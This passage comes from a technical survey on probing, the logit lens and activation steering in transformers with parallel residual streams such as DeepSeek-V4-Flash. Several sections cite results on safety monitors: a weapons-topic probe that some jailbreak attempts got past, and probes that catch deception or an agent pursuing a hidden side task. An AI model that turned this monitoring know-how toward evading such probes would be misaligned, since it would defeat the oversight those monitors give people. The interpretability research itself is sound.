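a row of $n$ numbers. If entry $i$ is close to zero for every later sublayer, and the final combination of streams gives it almost no weight either, then nothing in stream $i$ has a direct route to the rest of the model. The model may still use another copy of the same information, because each sublayer writes the same vector to several streams. So the probe may be right about what the model uses while reading a copy that it doesn't.

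A probe may do well on the stream but perform at chance on the inputs of later sublayers. In that case, removing the probe's direction from the stream leaves the output unchanged. It is better to probe the sublayer inputs and, if a probe succeeds there, to repeat the removal test, because a sublayer can receive information that its weights don't respond to.

Streams differ in how much they affect the model's predictions. Peng and colleagues took one stream's activation at one layer from a run on the original prompt and inserted it into a run on a prompt with a noun, verb or adjective changed. The predictions were more sensitive to streams 0 and 2 than to streams 1 and 3, and only stream 2 kept a strong effect well into the middle layers. They trained no probes, but a probe could plausibly read a property as easily from stream 1 as from stream 2, and so fail to reveal that difference. Because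 the model passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, the experiment measures any change in the predictions rather than their correctness.

A probe that reads information the model doesn't use can still serve as a monitor, as long as its signal keeps tracking the property when the domain changes. But explaining how the model arrives at its answer requires the removal test.

### What pooling layers has gained in ordinary models

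Stacking layers is the closest well-studied analogue to stacking streams. The results are mixed and depend heavily on what the pooled probe is compared with.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind probe a single layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and focus on how to combine tokens. With a typical random seed, the best method for combining them reached a test loss of 0.025 from that one layer, compared with 0.064 for the plain linear probe.

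Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained one linear probe on the concatenated activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They smoothed its score over 16 tokens during training and set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts by human testers got through, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. The full probe almost matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. A probe of this kind later screened all traffic in a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passed about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

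Other comparisons found less benefit from combining layers. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes on all layers usually only matched a probe on one layer at 80% of the model's depth, and their advantage was mainly over probes on shallow layers. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that concatenating three adjacent layers lowered AUROC, the chance that a positive example scores above a negative one, from 0.964 to 0.956.

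The largest apparent gain comes from *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026), where four selected layers of a text encoder averaged 64.07% accuracy, compared with 54.25% for the last layer. But the last layer is a weak baseline. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* finds the best single layer at 64% to 80% of depth in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. Selecting the layers does seem to matter, since taking the last four reached only 56.27%.

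Hollinsworth and colleagues compare several ways of pooling for detecting deception. They trained all their probes on six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, using about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. Two designs, one linear and one with a single hidden layer, fit a separate probe to each layer and average the scores. The other two use the layers jointly. One concatenates them, projects the result to 64 dimensions and uses its mean and covariance over tokens. The other is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. They tested whether the probes could spot the steps at which an agent works on a hidden side task.

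On most of the larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where both joint probes reached 0.98, the averaged nonlinear probes reached 0.94, and the averaged linear probes reached 0.89. K3 is the only model in the comparison known to use Attention Residuals, so it has no ordinary residual stream.

That may be a coincidence, but the block structure could also explain it. K3's blocks span roughly 12 layers each, and the six probed depths fall at about layers 28, 39, 51, 62, 74 and 84, each in a different block. If the recorded vector was the running sum of the current block, each single-layer probe received writes from only one block, while a joint probe received some of the writes from each of six blocks. If the recorded vector was the input to a sublayer, which draws on all the earlier blocks, this explanation fails.

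Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they did rule out another, that K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in the context. The joint probes also read many tokens, while the averaged probes read only one, and the joint probes have over 100 times as many parameters as the linear probes. Capacity accounts for some of the gap, since the averaged nonlinear probes closed about half of it.

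Results for layers may understate how much streams can add, because neighbouring layers of an ordinary transformer are largely redundant, whereas the streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash have an average cosine similarity of only 0.40. It is not yet known whether a probe can use any of this extra variety.

Agarwal and colleagues come closest to a test on parallel streams. In their four-stream retrieval model, the word-matching head is much like a linear probe because it maps an average of streams to one number per token. Retrieval improved slightly when this head and the meaning-matching head each read their own pair of streams instead of the mean of all four. But the heads and the model were trained together, so the streams could adapt to the heads, which can't happen when a probe is trained on a finished model.

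### The logit lens with several streams

The logit lens requires no training. It takes an intermediate activation, normalises it and multiplies it by the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. In an ordinary transformer, these scores are exactly what the model would output if every later sublayer added nothing to the residual stream.

That definition carries over to parallel streams. Let $a$ be the row of weights with which the model combines its final streams. If the later sublayers write nothing and routing stays frozen, the streams still pass through the remaining mixers, so the logits are

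$$\mathrm{norm}\big(a\,H_{\text{res},L-1} \cdots H_{\text{res},l}\,X_l\big)\,W_U.$$

If $a$ weights all streams equally and the mixers are doubly stochastic, the mixers drop out and this is the logit lens on the stream mean. With a learned final head like DeepSeek-V4's, the mixers remain, and applying the head directly to early streams can give some of them the wrong weight. The same rule works for Attention Residuals, where it means keeping the weights of the model's final read and leaving out every source written after the chosen depth.

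One can also apply the lens to each stream separately, but the results can be misleading. Suppose stream 1 gives the tokens "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome" scores of 3, 2 and 0, and stream 2 gives them 0, 2 and 3. The streams' top tokens are "Paris" and "Rome", but their sum ranks "Lyon" first, with 4 against 3 for each of the others. Dividing each stream by its own length also distorts the results, because a short stream can then get scores as large as a long one's even if it barely affects the output. Dividing every stream by the length of the combined vector instead makes the weighted per-stream scores add up to the combined logits.

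Per-stream results exist for two sets of small models, and neither shows streams with stable, distinct roles. An informal experiment from 2026 compared three language models of 781 million parameters that differed only in whether they used mHC, mHC-lite or an ordinary residual stream. On an example prompt, three of the four mHC streams had "floor" as their top token after the last layer, while the mHC-lite streams had different top tokens, including "sofa", "floor" and "end". The two designs differ only in how they make the mixer doubly stochastic, but each model was trained only once, so the difference in top tokens could just as well be chance.

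The lens also reached 90% of its final top-token accuracy by layer 22 in the mHC model, layer 31 in the model with an ordinary residual stream, and layer 35, the last layer, in the mHC-lite model. Final accuracy was about 38.2% in all three. Parallel streams alone can't explain why the mHC model reached 90% early, because the mHC-lite model also has them and did so later than the ordinary one.

Oldenburg and colleagues applied the logit lens to each stream of their adapted OLMo-2-1B, at every layer and token position. On prompts that the model completed with high confidence, they found no specialisation by stream. This is expected when the streams start as copies in a frozen pretrained model that averages them at the end. In their ablations, however, the most important stream changed with the prompt. Streams can therefore agree on the most likely token but differ in what they contribute,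 so the top token is a poor test of whether a stream is redundant.

### A default procedure

The steps below combine the arguments and results above. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole on a multi-stream model.

1. Set aside one whole domain for the final test. Split the remaining examples so that all variants of a question or document stay together.

2. Fit probes on the stream mean and the sublayer input at several depths, including some between 60% and 80%, where single layers tend to work best in ordinary models. In a model with dense cross-layer connections, use the sublayer inputs and the stored outputs, not the running sum of a block.

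3. Centre and scale each stream, then fit the tied probe at the best few depths. Add the stacked probe if there are thousands of labels, with a stronger penalty or fewer dimensions if the labels don't clearly outnumber the weights.

4. Choose the site, input and penalty on validation folds. Refit the chosen probe with control labels to see how much it can memorise and whether the split leaks.

5. Run the chosen probe and the best 4,096-weight probe (or its equivalent in another model) on the held-out domain. Keep the larger one only if its lead exceeds the variation between folds or random seeds.

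6. Before claiming that the model uses the information, compute the weights $r_{l \to j}$, probe the inputs of later sublayers and remove the direction. For a pure monitor this step is optional, but the held-out domain is not.

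## Steering a model with parallel streams

A steering vector has to reach the sublayers that produce a behaviour with enough strength to change their output. In an ordinary transformer, a vector added to the residual stream reaches every later sublayer with weight one. With parallel streams, the amount that arrives depends on which streams hold the vector, how strongly each later sublayer reads them and what the mixers do in between. You can calculate this amount from recorded routing weights before generating any steered text.

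### How much of the vector arrives

Treat the steering vector $v$ as a row of $d$ numbers and add $a_i v$ to stream $i$ just before sublayer $l$. Stacking the numbers $a_i$ in a column $a$ turns the streams into $X_l + a\,v$. With frozen routing, the input to sublayer $l$ or any later sublayer $k$ becomes

$$u_k' = u_k + \underbrace{\big(h_{\text{pre},k}\,H_{\text{res},k-1}\cdots H_{\text{res},l}\,a\big)}_{c_k}\,v + \text{responses},$$

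where the responses are the changes that $v$ causes in the outputs of the sublayers in between. For $k = l$ there are no mixers and no responses, and $c_l = h_{\text{pre},l}\,a$.

Suppose we add $v$ equally to all streams, so that $a$ is a column of ones. Each row of an mHC mixer sums to one, so $H_{\text{res}}\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$ and every mixer leaves the addition unchanged. Then $c_k$ is the sum of sublayer $k$'s read weights, however many mixers lie between the addition and that sublayer.

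If one adds $v$ to stream $j$ only, sublayer $l$ receives it with weight $h_{\text{pre},j}$. The mixer then leaves a share $(H_{\text{res}})_{jj}$ in stream $j$ and moves a share $(H_{\text{res}})_{ij}$ to each other stream $i$. Because each column of $H_{\text{res}}$ sums to one, the shares add up to $v$, and the stream mean keeps its $v/n$.

In practice, the result for adding a vector equally to all streams is the more exact one, because it depends only on the row sums, and Sinkhorn-Knopp leaves its error in the column sums. Over many mixers, the gain of about 1.6 that Xie and colleagues measured could increase the total of a vector added to one stream by up to 60%, but it can't change a vector added equally to all of them.

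Neither result holds for unconstrained hyper-connections. If row $i$ of the product of mixers sums to 5, an equal addition arrives in stream $i$ at five times its original size, and it may arrive in other streams larger, smaller or with its sign reversed. Read weights can also be negative. With weights of 0.7, −0.6, 0.1 and −0.1, an equal addition reaches the sublayer at a tenth of its size, and slightly different weights would reverse its sign. The formula for $c_k$ still holds, but one has to evaluate it for each token instead of relying on a sum of positive weights. Guo and colleagues' orthogonal mixers do not, in general, preserve an equal addition either.

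With identity mixing, as in Hy4-preview, all the mixers drop out of the calculation, so $c_k = h_{\text{pre},k}\,a$ at every depth. A vector added to stream 2 reaches each later sublayer scaled by that sublayer's read weight for stream 2.

### An example with four streams

Suppose the steering vector $v$ has length 10 and the next sublayer reads the four streams with weights 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. Adding $v$ to all four streams adds a vector of length 10 to the sublayer's input. The added vector has length 7 if $v$ is added only to stream 1 and 0.5 if it is added only to stream 3, so the choice of streams can change the steering strength by a factor of 20.

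The weights in this example sum to one for convenience. In *DeepSeek-V4* they can sum to anything between 0 and 4, but a larger sum doesn't by itself mean stronger steering, because the same weights multiply the streams' ordinary content before normalisation. A better measure of the dose is the length of the added part relative to the unsteered input:

$$\rho_k = \frac{|c_k|\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert u_k\rVert}.$$

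If $u_k$ has length 40 and is orthogonal to $v$, the three additions turn it by 14 degrees, 10 degrees and less than 1 degree.

Equal addition also disturbs the model more. It changes each of the four streams by 10, which changes the stack by a total length of 20. If the total is limited to 10, each stream changes by 5 and the sublayer receives 5, compared with 7 when the whole change goes into stream 1. Splitting the change in proportion to the read weights delivers the most under this limit, 7.3, but that split suits only one sublayer. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most heavily read stream changes with depth, so a vector added to the stream that one sublayer reads most may have little effect on later sublayers.

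### How fast one stream leaks

Zhao and colleagues measured the average deviation $\delta$ of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's mixers from the identity, but their measurements don't show where the exchanged content goes. We can make an estimate by assuming uniform leakage, meaning that at every sublayer each stream passes the same share $\varepsilon$ to each of the other three.

1. The mixer then has $\varepsilon$ in its 12 off-diagonal entries and $1-3\varepsilon$ on the diagonal. Its absolute deviations from the identity add up to $12\varepsilon + 4\cdot 3\varepsilon = 24\varepsilon$. Dividing by the 16 entries gives $\delta = 1.5\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = 2\delta/3$.

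2. Such a mixer multiplies any difference between streams by $1 - 4\varepsilon = 1 - 8\delta/3$.

3. A vector $v$ in one stream equals $v/4$ in every stream, which the mixers preserve, plus a deviation of $3v/4$ in the chosen stream and $-v/4$ in each of the others. Only the deviation shrinks. After $N$ sublayers, the share left in the chosen stream is

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\Big(1-\tfrac{8\delta}{3}\Big)^{N}.$$

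| Layers crossed | Sublayers $N$ | Average $\delta$ | Factor per sublayer | Left in the chosen stream | In each other stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–21 | 44 | 0.046 | 0.877 | 25% | 25% |
| 22–42 | 42 | 0.009 | 0.976 | 52% | 16% |

By the end of layer 21, adding $v$ to any one stream gives the same result as adding $v/4$ to all four at the start. Much of this spreading between streams happens early, and after five layers the chosen stream holds only about 45% of $v$.

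The assumption affects the numbers substantially. If the streams exchanged content only in two fixed pairs, with the same average $\delta$, the chosen stream would keep 50% over the early layers and 61% over the late ones. Mixing also varies with depth. Zhao and colleagues found a last spike in the attention sublayer of layer 22, after which 32 of the remaining 40 mixers deviate by less than 0.01. A vector added just after that sublayer should therefore leak into the other streams more slowly than one added just before it. Multiplying the recorded mixers together gives an actual figure for each stream instead of an estimate.

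Leakage can even make a badly placed vector more effective. Suppose a vector of length 10 is added to stream 1 at layer 22, and a sublayer near the end reads the four streams with weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.70. Without leakage, the sublayer would receive 0.5. With the shares in the table, it receives $10\,(0.05\cdot 0.52 + 0.95\cdot 0.16) \approx 1.8$, still far less than the 10 it would receive if the same vector were added to every stream.

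Relying on one stream has a further problem. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer, fixed vectors work well in lower and middle layers and less well in higher ones. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaves similarly, a vector added to one stream stays there best at the depths where fixed vectors work worst. A vector added equally to all streams persists at any depth, which is a good reason to make equal addition the default.

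### The routing changes too

So far the routing weights have stayed frozen. In the running model they respond, because mHC computes them from the streams that now contain $v$. Each weight starts from a score, which is the normalised stack multiplied by a learned column of $nd$ numbers. Cut that column into $n$ pieces, one per stream, and call their sum $g$. Adding $v$ to all streams changes the score by roughly

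$$\alpha\,\frac{v \cdot g}{r},$$

where $r$ is the root mean square of the stack's entries and $\alpha$ the learned scale. A four-stream model has 24 such scores per sublayer (four for reading, four for writing and 16 for mixing), so one can calculate before any steered run which of them a given $v$ will move.

One could then remove from $v$ the components that change the routing. For one sublayer, this removes at most 24 of the 4,096 dimensions. For all 86 sublayers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it could remove 2,064, about half the space, and probably much of the steering direction too. Nobody seems to have tried this, even for one sublayer.

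Even with those components removed, a very large $v$ still affects routing, because it raises $r$ and so shrinks the contribution of everything else in the streams to the scores. As $v$ grows, the normalised stack approaches the same vector for every token, so the model reads, writes and mixes the streams in nearly the same way whatever the text is about. Since mHC's read weights are always positive, live routing can't reverse the sign of a vector added equally to every stream, but it can change how much of that vector arrives and how much of the other content arrives with it.

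The timing differs in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), where each sublayer reads the streams with weights that the previous sublayer computed. Adding $v$ to the streams before sublayer $l$ doesn't change that sublayer's read weights, so it receives exactly the calculated amount of $v$. The addition immediately changes sublayer $l$'s write weights and mixer, but the read weights first change at sublayer $l+1$.

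DeepSeek's fast implementation of this design uses a single program to update the streams, compute the next sublayer's input and gather what it needs for the next weights. If a steering vector is added to the stored streams after this program has run, the input to sublayer $l$ has already been computed, so the vector first reaches sublayer $l+1$. Experimenters who need exact control should use the slower implementation, which performs these steps separately.

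### Steering at the sublayer output

A vector $v$ added to the sublayer output $o_l$ goes through the model's own write map. Stream $i$ receives $h_{\text{post},i}\,v$, which corresponds to $a = h_{\text{post}}^\top$ in the formulas above, except that the first sublayer to receive it is $l+1$. The stream mean moves by $\bar h_l\,v$, where the average write weight $\bar h_l$ varies by token, so a fixed $v$ shifts the mean by different amounts at different tokens. But sublayer $l$ has already computed its routing from the unedited streams, so the edit can't change how the write map distributes $v$ across them.

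The best-known example is DwarfStar 4 (ds4), an inference engine that antirez, the creator of the Redis database, built around DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 2026. According to DwarfStar's documentation, it runs on Macs with 96 gigabytes of memory, or less if the engine loads parts of the model from disk. DS4's *Directional Steering*, the guide in the project's repository, gives the edit as

$$y' = y - s\,(\hat v_l \cdot y)\,\hat v_l,$$

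where $y$ is an attention or feed-forward output of width 4,096, $\hat v_l$ is a direction of length one for layer $l$, and $s$ is the strength. By default the engine edits the feed-forward outputs of all 43 layers and leaves attention alone. The guide recommends feed-forward outputs as the usual first target because they come late enough in each layer to represent behaviour, style and topic. It adds that steering attention outputs can be more fragile.

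The formula multiplies the output's existing component along $\hat v_l$ by $1-s$. A strength of 1 removes the component, −1 doubles it and 2 reverses it. An output with no component in that direction does not change at any strength.

The project's demonstration used 100 pairs of prompts that ask for the same information tersely or in detail, and subtracted the average for the detailed prompts from the average for the terse ones. When asked why databases use indexes, the model answered in 67 words at strength −1, 136 at 0 and 140 at 1. It answered a question about DNS (the internet's system for looking up addresses) in 44 words without steering and 171 at strength 2.

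This evidence is anecdotal, with one answer per setting. On the first prompt, steering had a clear effect in the terse direction and practically none in the other. The project's sample commands limit answers to between 160 and 220 tokens, very roughly 120 to 165 English words, so a similar limit may have cut the longer answers short. Goedecke also notes in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* that prompting can produce the same change. The demonstration makes it plausible that steering at sublayer outputs works in a four-stream model, but it doesn't show that this works better than steering the streams.

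### Removing a direction

The weak effect at strength 1 could also have to do with what an edit at the output leaves behind. Multiply the update equation by a direction $\hat v$ to follow the streams' components along it:

$$X_{l+1}\,\hat v^\top = H_{\text{res}}\,X_l\,\hat v^\top + h_{\text{post}}^\top\,(o_l\,\hat v^\top).$$

Removing $\hat v$ from the sublayer output sets only the last term to zero. The first term, which contains what the embedding and earlier sublayers wrote to the streams, doesn't change. If the stream mean has a component of 6 along $\hat v$ and the sublayer would have added 0.5, the component stays at 6 instead of rising to 6.5. Removing the direction from every later output only prevents further additions. It may even leave a larger component than no intervention would, because it also removes any output that would have cancelled part of the 6.

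An ordinary transformer has the same limitation. By default, the ds4 engine edits every feed-forward output, but attention outputs and the embedding can still supply the direction.

To remove a direction $\hat v$ that is already in the streams, one has to project it out of each stream separately, replacing $X_l$ with $X_l - (X_l\hat v^\top)\,\hat v$. Each stream then has no component along $\hat v$, and neither does any linear combination of the streams. Only a new write can therefore bring the direction back. Mixers and read maps cannot, even in unconstrained hyper-connections and under live routing.

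Removing the direction from the stream mean can still leave some of it in a sublayer's input. Suppose two streams have components of 4 and 0 along it. Their mean is 2, and subtracting 2 from each gives 2 and −2. The mean is now zero, but a sublayer with read weights of 0.9 and 0.1 still receives a component of 1.6.

### Comparing the options

The comparison below assumes mHC. All of it follows from the equations except the claim that ds4 supports output edits. No published experiment seems to compare these options on the same model.

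| Where to add the vector | Persistence | Side effects | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All streams equally | Full, at any depth | Changes every stream and can shift routing at once | One vector and no choice of stream, but the software must expose the streams |
| One stream | Spreads to the others, quickly in early layers | Smaller total change, but an uneven dose across sublayers and tokens | Requires routing measurements to choose the stream |
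| A separate vector for each stream | The average persists, the differences shrink | Can match the natural difference between two sets of texts | Needs $n$ vectors and more examples to estimate them |
| Sublayer input | Only through that sublayer's output | Most contained, since that sublayer's routing doesn't respond | One vector of width $d$, but the edit acts at one sublayer |
| Sublayer output | The average persists, scaled by the write weights | Dose varies by token, and routing responds from the next sublayer on | Easiest in practice, and ds4 supports it for removal and amplification |

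Adding the same vector to every stream may take little programming. The Transformers library's documentation for *DeepSeek-V4* describes the streams as one array with dimensions for batch, token, stream and width. Ordinary steering code that adds a vector of width $d$ to this array adds it to all four streams, because array libraries repeat the vector along the missing dimensions. Extraction with the same code is less convenient, because selecting the last token returns four vectors instead of one and the experimenter has to decide what to do with them.

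### Extract the vector where you will add it

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) adds its difference-of-means vectors at the position and location they came from. With one residual stream, this mostly means using the same layer, but when streams run in parallel, two sites at the same depth can give different vectors for a reason unrelated to the streams' content.

Suppose stream 1 has a component of 20 along some direction for all texts, and the sublayer reads it with weight 0.6 on examples of a behaviour and 0.5 on other texts. The sublayer input then differs by $12 - 10 = 2$ along this direction, while the stream doesn't differ. Adding this difference to the sublayer input reproduces one that normally occurs there. If it is added to the streams instead, it creates a difference that never occurs there, and later sublayers with other read weights also receive it.

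Activations can also have a much larger norm in one stream than in another, so a steering vector moved between them may need a very different strength. Peng and colleagues warn that similar streams are not necessarily interchangeable, so even rescaling the vector doesn't guarantee the same effect.

A vector that is added equally to every stream should be computed as the difference between the stream means. This fails when shifts in different streams cancel. If the behaviour shifts stream 1 by $w$ and stream 2 by $-w$, the mean does not change, and each stream needs its own vector. A vector for steering a sublayer's output should be computed from that sublayer's outputs. DS4 does this, and its extractor also records activations from the same program that later runs the edited model, which avoids a mismatch between numerically different versions.

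The token position has to match as well. Chat models wrap the user's text in marker tokens, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of these tokens differs between models, which can change the best position for extraction. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead averages over all tokens of the answer. In mHC the routing weights vary by token, so a vector taken from a marker token may be scaled differently when the model is writing prose.

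### When steering fails

If steering has no effect, the vector may be in a stream that later sublayers hardly read. It helps to compute $\rho_k$ for those sublayers before raising the strength. If $\rho_k$ is tiny, switching to equal addition or a different stream is the better next step. If it is close to its value in a setting that works, the direction is probably wrong, or those sublayers don't use it.

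Raising the steering strength in a stream that the model barely reads is a poor way to fix a weak effect. The vector leaks into streams that the model does read, and it increases $r$ in the routing formula even though little of it reaches the next sublayer. Steering can therefore go from having no visible effect to damaging the output, with no useful range in between.

Steering too strongly typically makes a model repeat itself. The ds4 guide lists two other signs, ignoring the prompt and losing factual content, and reports that strengths of −2 or −3 along its terse direction can end in repetition on some prompts. In ordinary models, *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* attributes part of the problem to addition changing an activation's length as well as its direction, and uses a rotation that preserves length as an alternative. Rotation would make little difference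 at a sublayer input in mHC, because normalisation discards the length anyway. In the streams, length affects how much each one contributes to later reads, so rotating each stream separately might do less damage than addition, though this is untested.

In a third kind of failure, freezing the routing removes the vector's effect. This means the vector works by changing which streams the model uses, so it may behave quite differently on texts that the model already routes differently.

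### A procedure for extraction, placement and strength

The procedure combines the derivations with practice from ordinary models. Nobody has validated it on a multi-stream model.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in the target behaviour and little else. The ds4 example used 100. Keep some aside for choosing the strength and others for the final test, and fix the token positions relative to the chat markers.

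2. Run the unmodified model and record the streams, sublayer outputs and routing weights at several depths. Include lower and middle layers, where fixed vectors worked best in Qwen3-4B.

3. Take the difference between the average stream means and add it equally to all streams. If the software exposes only sublayer outputs, extract and edit there. If the difference in the mean is small but individual streams differ clearly, try a separate vector for each stream.

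4. Calculate $\rho_k$ for the next several sublayers and set the strength by this ratio, not by the multiplier on $v$. A ratio of 0.1 at the first sublayer is an arbitrary but cautious start. Double it until the behaviour changes or the text deteriorates, then try values in between.

5. At the chosen strength, add a random vector scaled to the same $\rho_k$ at the first sublayer. If it changes the behaviour about as much, the effect comes from disturbing the model and not from the direction.

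6. Compare live with frozen routing, and choose the final strength with live routing. Test the result on unrelated tasks too, including multi-step arithmetic, since restricting the write weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash damaged mathematics far more than knowledge questions.

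## Intervening at several sites at once

An edit at one depth can fail even at the right strength, because other parts of the model may contribute to the same property. If ten sublayers each write an equal amount along some direction, zeroing one sublayer's output leaves nine tenths of the total. Projecting the direction out of the residual stream removes everything written along it so far, but later sublayers can write along it again.

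Later sublayers can also make up for what an edit removed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work in which normally dormant components became active once researchers ablated another component. Suppose sublayer A writes 3 along a direction, and a later sublayer B writes 2 along it only when A's contribution is missing. Ablating A alone lowers the total from 3 to 2, ablating B alone changes nothing, and ablating both lowers the total to 0.

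Dense cross-layer connections are another reason to intervene at several sites. One stored output can supply most of one sublayer's input and almost none of another's, so editing a single source may have little effect on the sublayers that matter.

### Double counting on the skip path

In an ordinary transformer, additions at several layers pile up. Add $v$ to the residual stream before sublayers $l_1 < \dots < l_k$, with strengths $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$. The stream before a later sublayer $j$ is then

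$$x'_j = x_j + \Big(\sum_{i:\,l_i \le j}\alpha_i\Big)\,v + \text{responses}.$$

If the same vector $v$ is added with strength 1 at each of $k$ sites, the skip path carries a total of $kv$ after the last site. Steering at all 32 layers of a model with strength 1 therefore adds $32v$ by the end.

Steering at several layers can overshoot even when each layer uses its own vector. The difference of means at layer 21 already includes the difference at layer 20, because the skip path carries it forward. If steering at layer 20 worked perfectly, it would already shift the activation at layer 21 by layer 21's full vector. Adding that vector again would bring the shift to twice the difference in means between the two sets of examples.

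In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) measured how much steering vectors from different layers overlap. They steered Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B towards six personality traits and measured the probability of the yes-or-no answer that fits the trait. Vectors from the most effective middle layers had an average pairwise cosine of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. If $k$ vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of $c$, their sum is $\sqrt{k + k(k-1)c}$ times as long as one of them. With four vectors and a cosine of 0.65, the sum is 3.4 times as long.

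Steering Llama at full strength in the four layers with the largest average individual effects lowered the probability of the matching answer by 3.97 points and raised the perplexity of the model's explanations by 142.57. With each vector divided by $\sqrt 4$, steering raised the probability by 10.12 points and perplexity by only 3.20. One trait on Llama accounts for 97% of the severe fluency failures in the study, so most traits would show a much smaller contrast in perplexity.

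Dividing each of $k$ equal-length vectors by $\sqrt k$ keeps the length of their sum constant only if the vectors are orthogonal. If every pair has a cosine of 0.65, four halved vectors add up to 1.7 times the length of one original vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{k+k(k-1)c}$, where $c$ is the pairwise cosine, corrects for the overlap. For identical vectors, this equals dividing by $k$.

Two methods with the same total strength can expose the model to quite different amounts of the steering vector. A vector of length 10 added before sublayer 20 reaches every later sublayer with length 10. If it is split equally over sublayers 20, 24, 28 and 32, the sublayers receive it with length 2.5, then 5, then 7.5, and with the full 10 only from sublayer 32 onward.

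The shape of the split seems to matter. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the steering strength over depth along a bell curve. At equal budgets, this beat uniform, random and box-shaped splits, and it improved honesty over steering the best single layer in six of seven models. Part of the gain could come from how many sublayers each split affects, since steering applied early acts on more sublayers than steering applied late.

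Projecting the same direction out at every layer doesn't double count, because each projection removes only what the model has written along that direction since the last one. Setting the component along $\hat v$ to a target value $\tau$, by replacing $x$ with $x + (\tau - \hat v \cdot x)\,\hat v$, also avoids double counting, because a second application right after the first changes nothing.

### Results from steering many sites

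Steering many sites at once dates back at least to Inference-Time Intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful. The method ranks attention heads by how well a linear classifier on each head's output separates the examples, then adds a vector to each of the top-ranked heads. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Li's team found this worked better than steering all heads. In *DISCO*'s own test on questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the share of true and informative answers from 46.1% to 67.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 67.5% in Gemma-2-9B.

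Steering more layers doesn't always help. In *First-Order Steering* (2026), steering all layers instead of one raised average adherence to the target behaviours from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% on Gemma, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% on Mistral. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) ranked layers by how strongly certain tokens attended to a prefix that evokes the concept. On a sample of 25 concepts, steering every layer worked best in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 layers worked best, though steering roughly half worked comparably well.

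Choosing the layers may not require searching through combinations. Nelwan and Wicaksono picked, for each input, the three layers with the largest individual effects. The average result was within about 2.6 points of the best of all 4,960 possible triples. Both selections used the correct answers, so although this shows that the search is easy, it leaves open whether a deployed system would know which layers to pick.

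The number of steered layers can also control steering strength. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method that scales attention keys. The resulting shift in activations levelled off almost immediately as the scaling factor grew, but rose smoothly with the number of steered layers.

A learned gate can limit double counting automatically. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to tell toxic text from neutral text. For steering by addition, the update becomes

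$$x \leftarrow x + h_l(x)\,\alpha\,v_l,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the classifier's estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the token's activation belongs to toxic text. Once earlier layers have pushed an activation out of the toxic region, later gates should be nearly closed.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain addition lowered the toxicity score of the model's continuations from 25.5% to 13.7%, and gated addition lowered it to 8.6%. Both figures come from the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. The best version that trained the gates together with a more flexible steering method had lower toxicity than separately trained gates on Gemma-2-2B (0.9% against 2.3%), but higher toxicity on Qwen2.5-1.5B (5.2% against 4.0%).

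### An average instead of a sum

With Attention Residuals, a sublayer reads a weighted average of the stored sources. If one adds $\alpha_i v$ to each source $i$ and freezes the routing, reader $l$ receives

$$\Big(\sum_{i<l} a_{i,l}\,\alpha_i\Big)\,v$$

plus the responses of earlier sublayers. The weights sum to one, so adding $v$ to the embedding and to every sublayer output delivers $v$ exactly once. In an ordinary transformer, the same edits to the embedding and the first 100 outputs would deliver $101v$.

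A vector added to a single source reaches different sublayers with much less even strength than one added to every source. In the earlier example with made-up weights, source 2 has a weight of 0.01 in sublayer 3 and 0.70 in sublayer 4. A vector of length 10 added only to source 2 therefore has length 0.1 when it reaches sublayer 3 and length 7 when it reaches sublayer 4. The same vector added to every source reaches both sublayers with length 10.

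Kimi K3 uses the block version, where double counting returns within each block. Each block sums its roughly 23 sublayer outputs with weight one, so adding $v$ to every output adds about $23v$ to the block sum. To deliver $v$ once, one can add it to the embedding and to the first sublayer output of each block.

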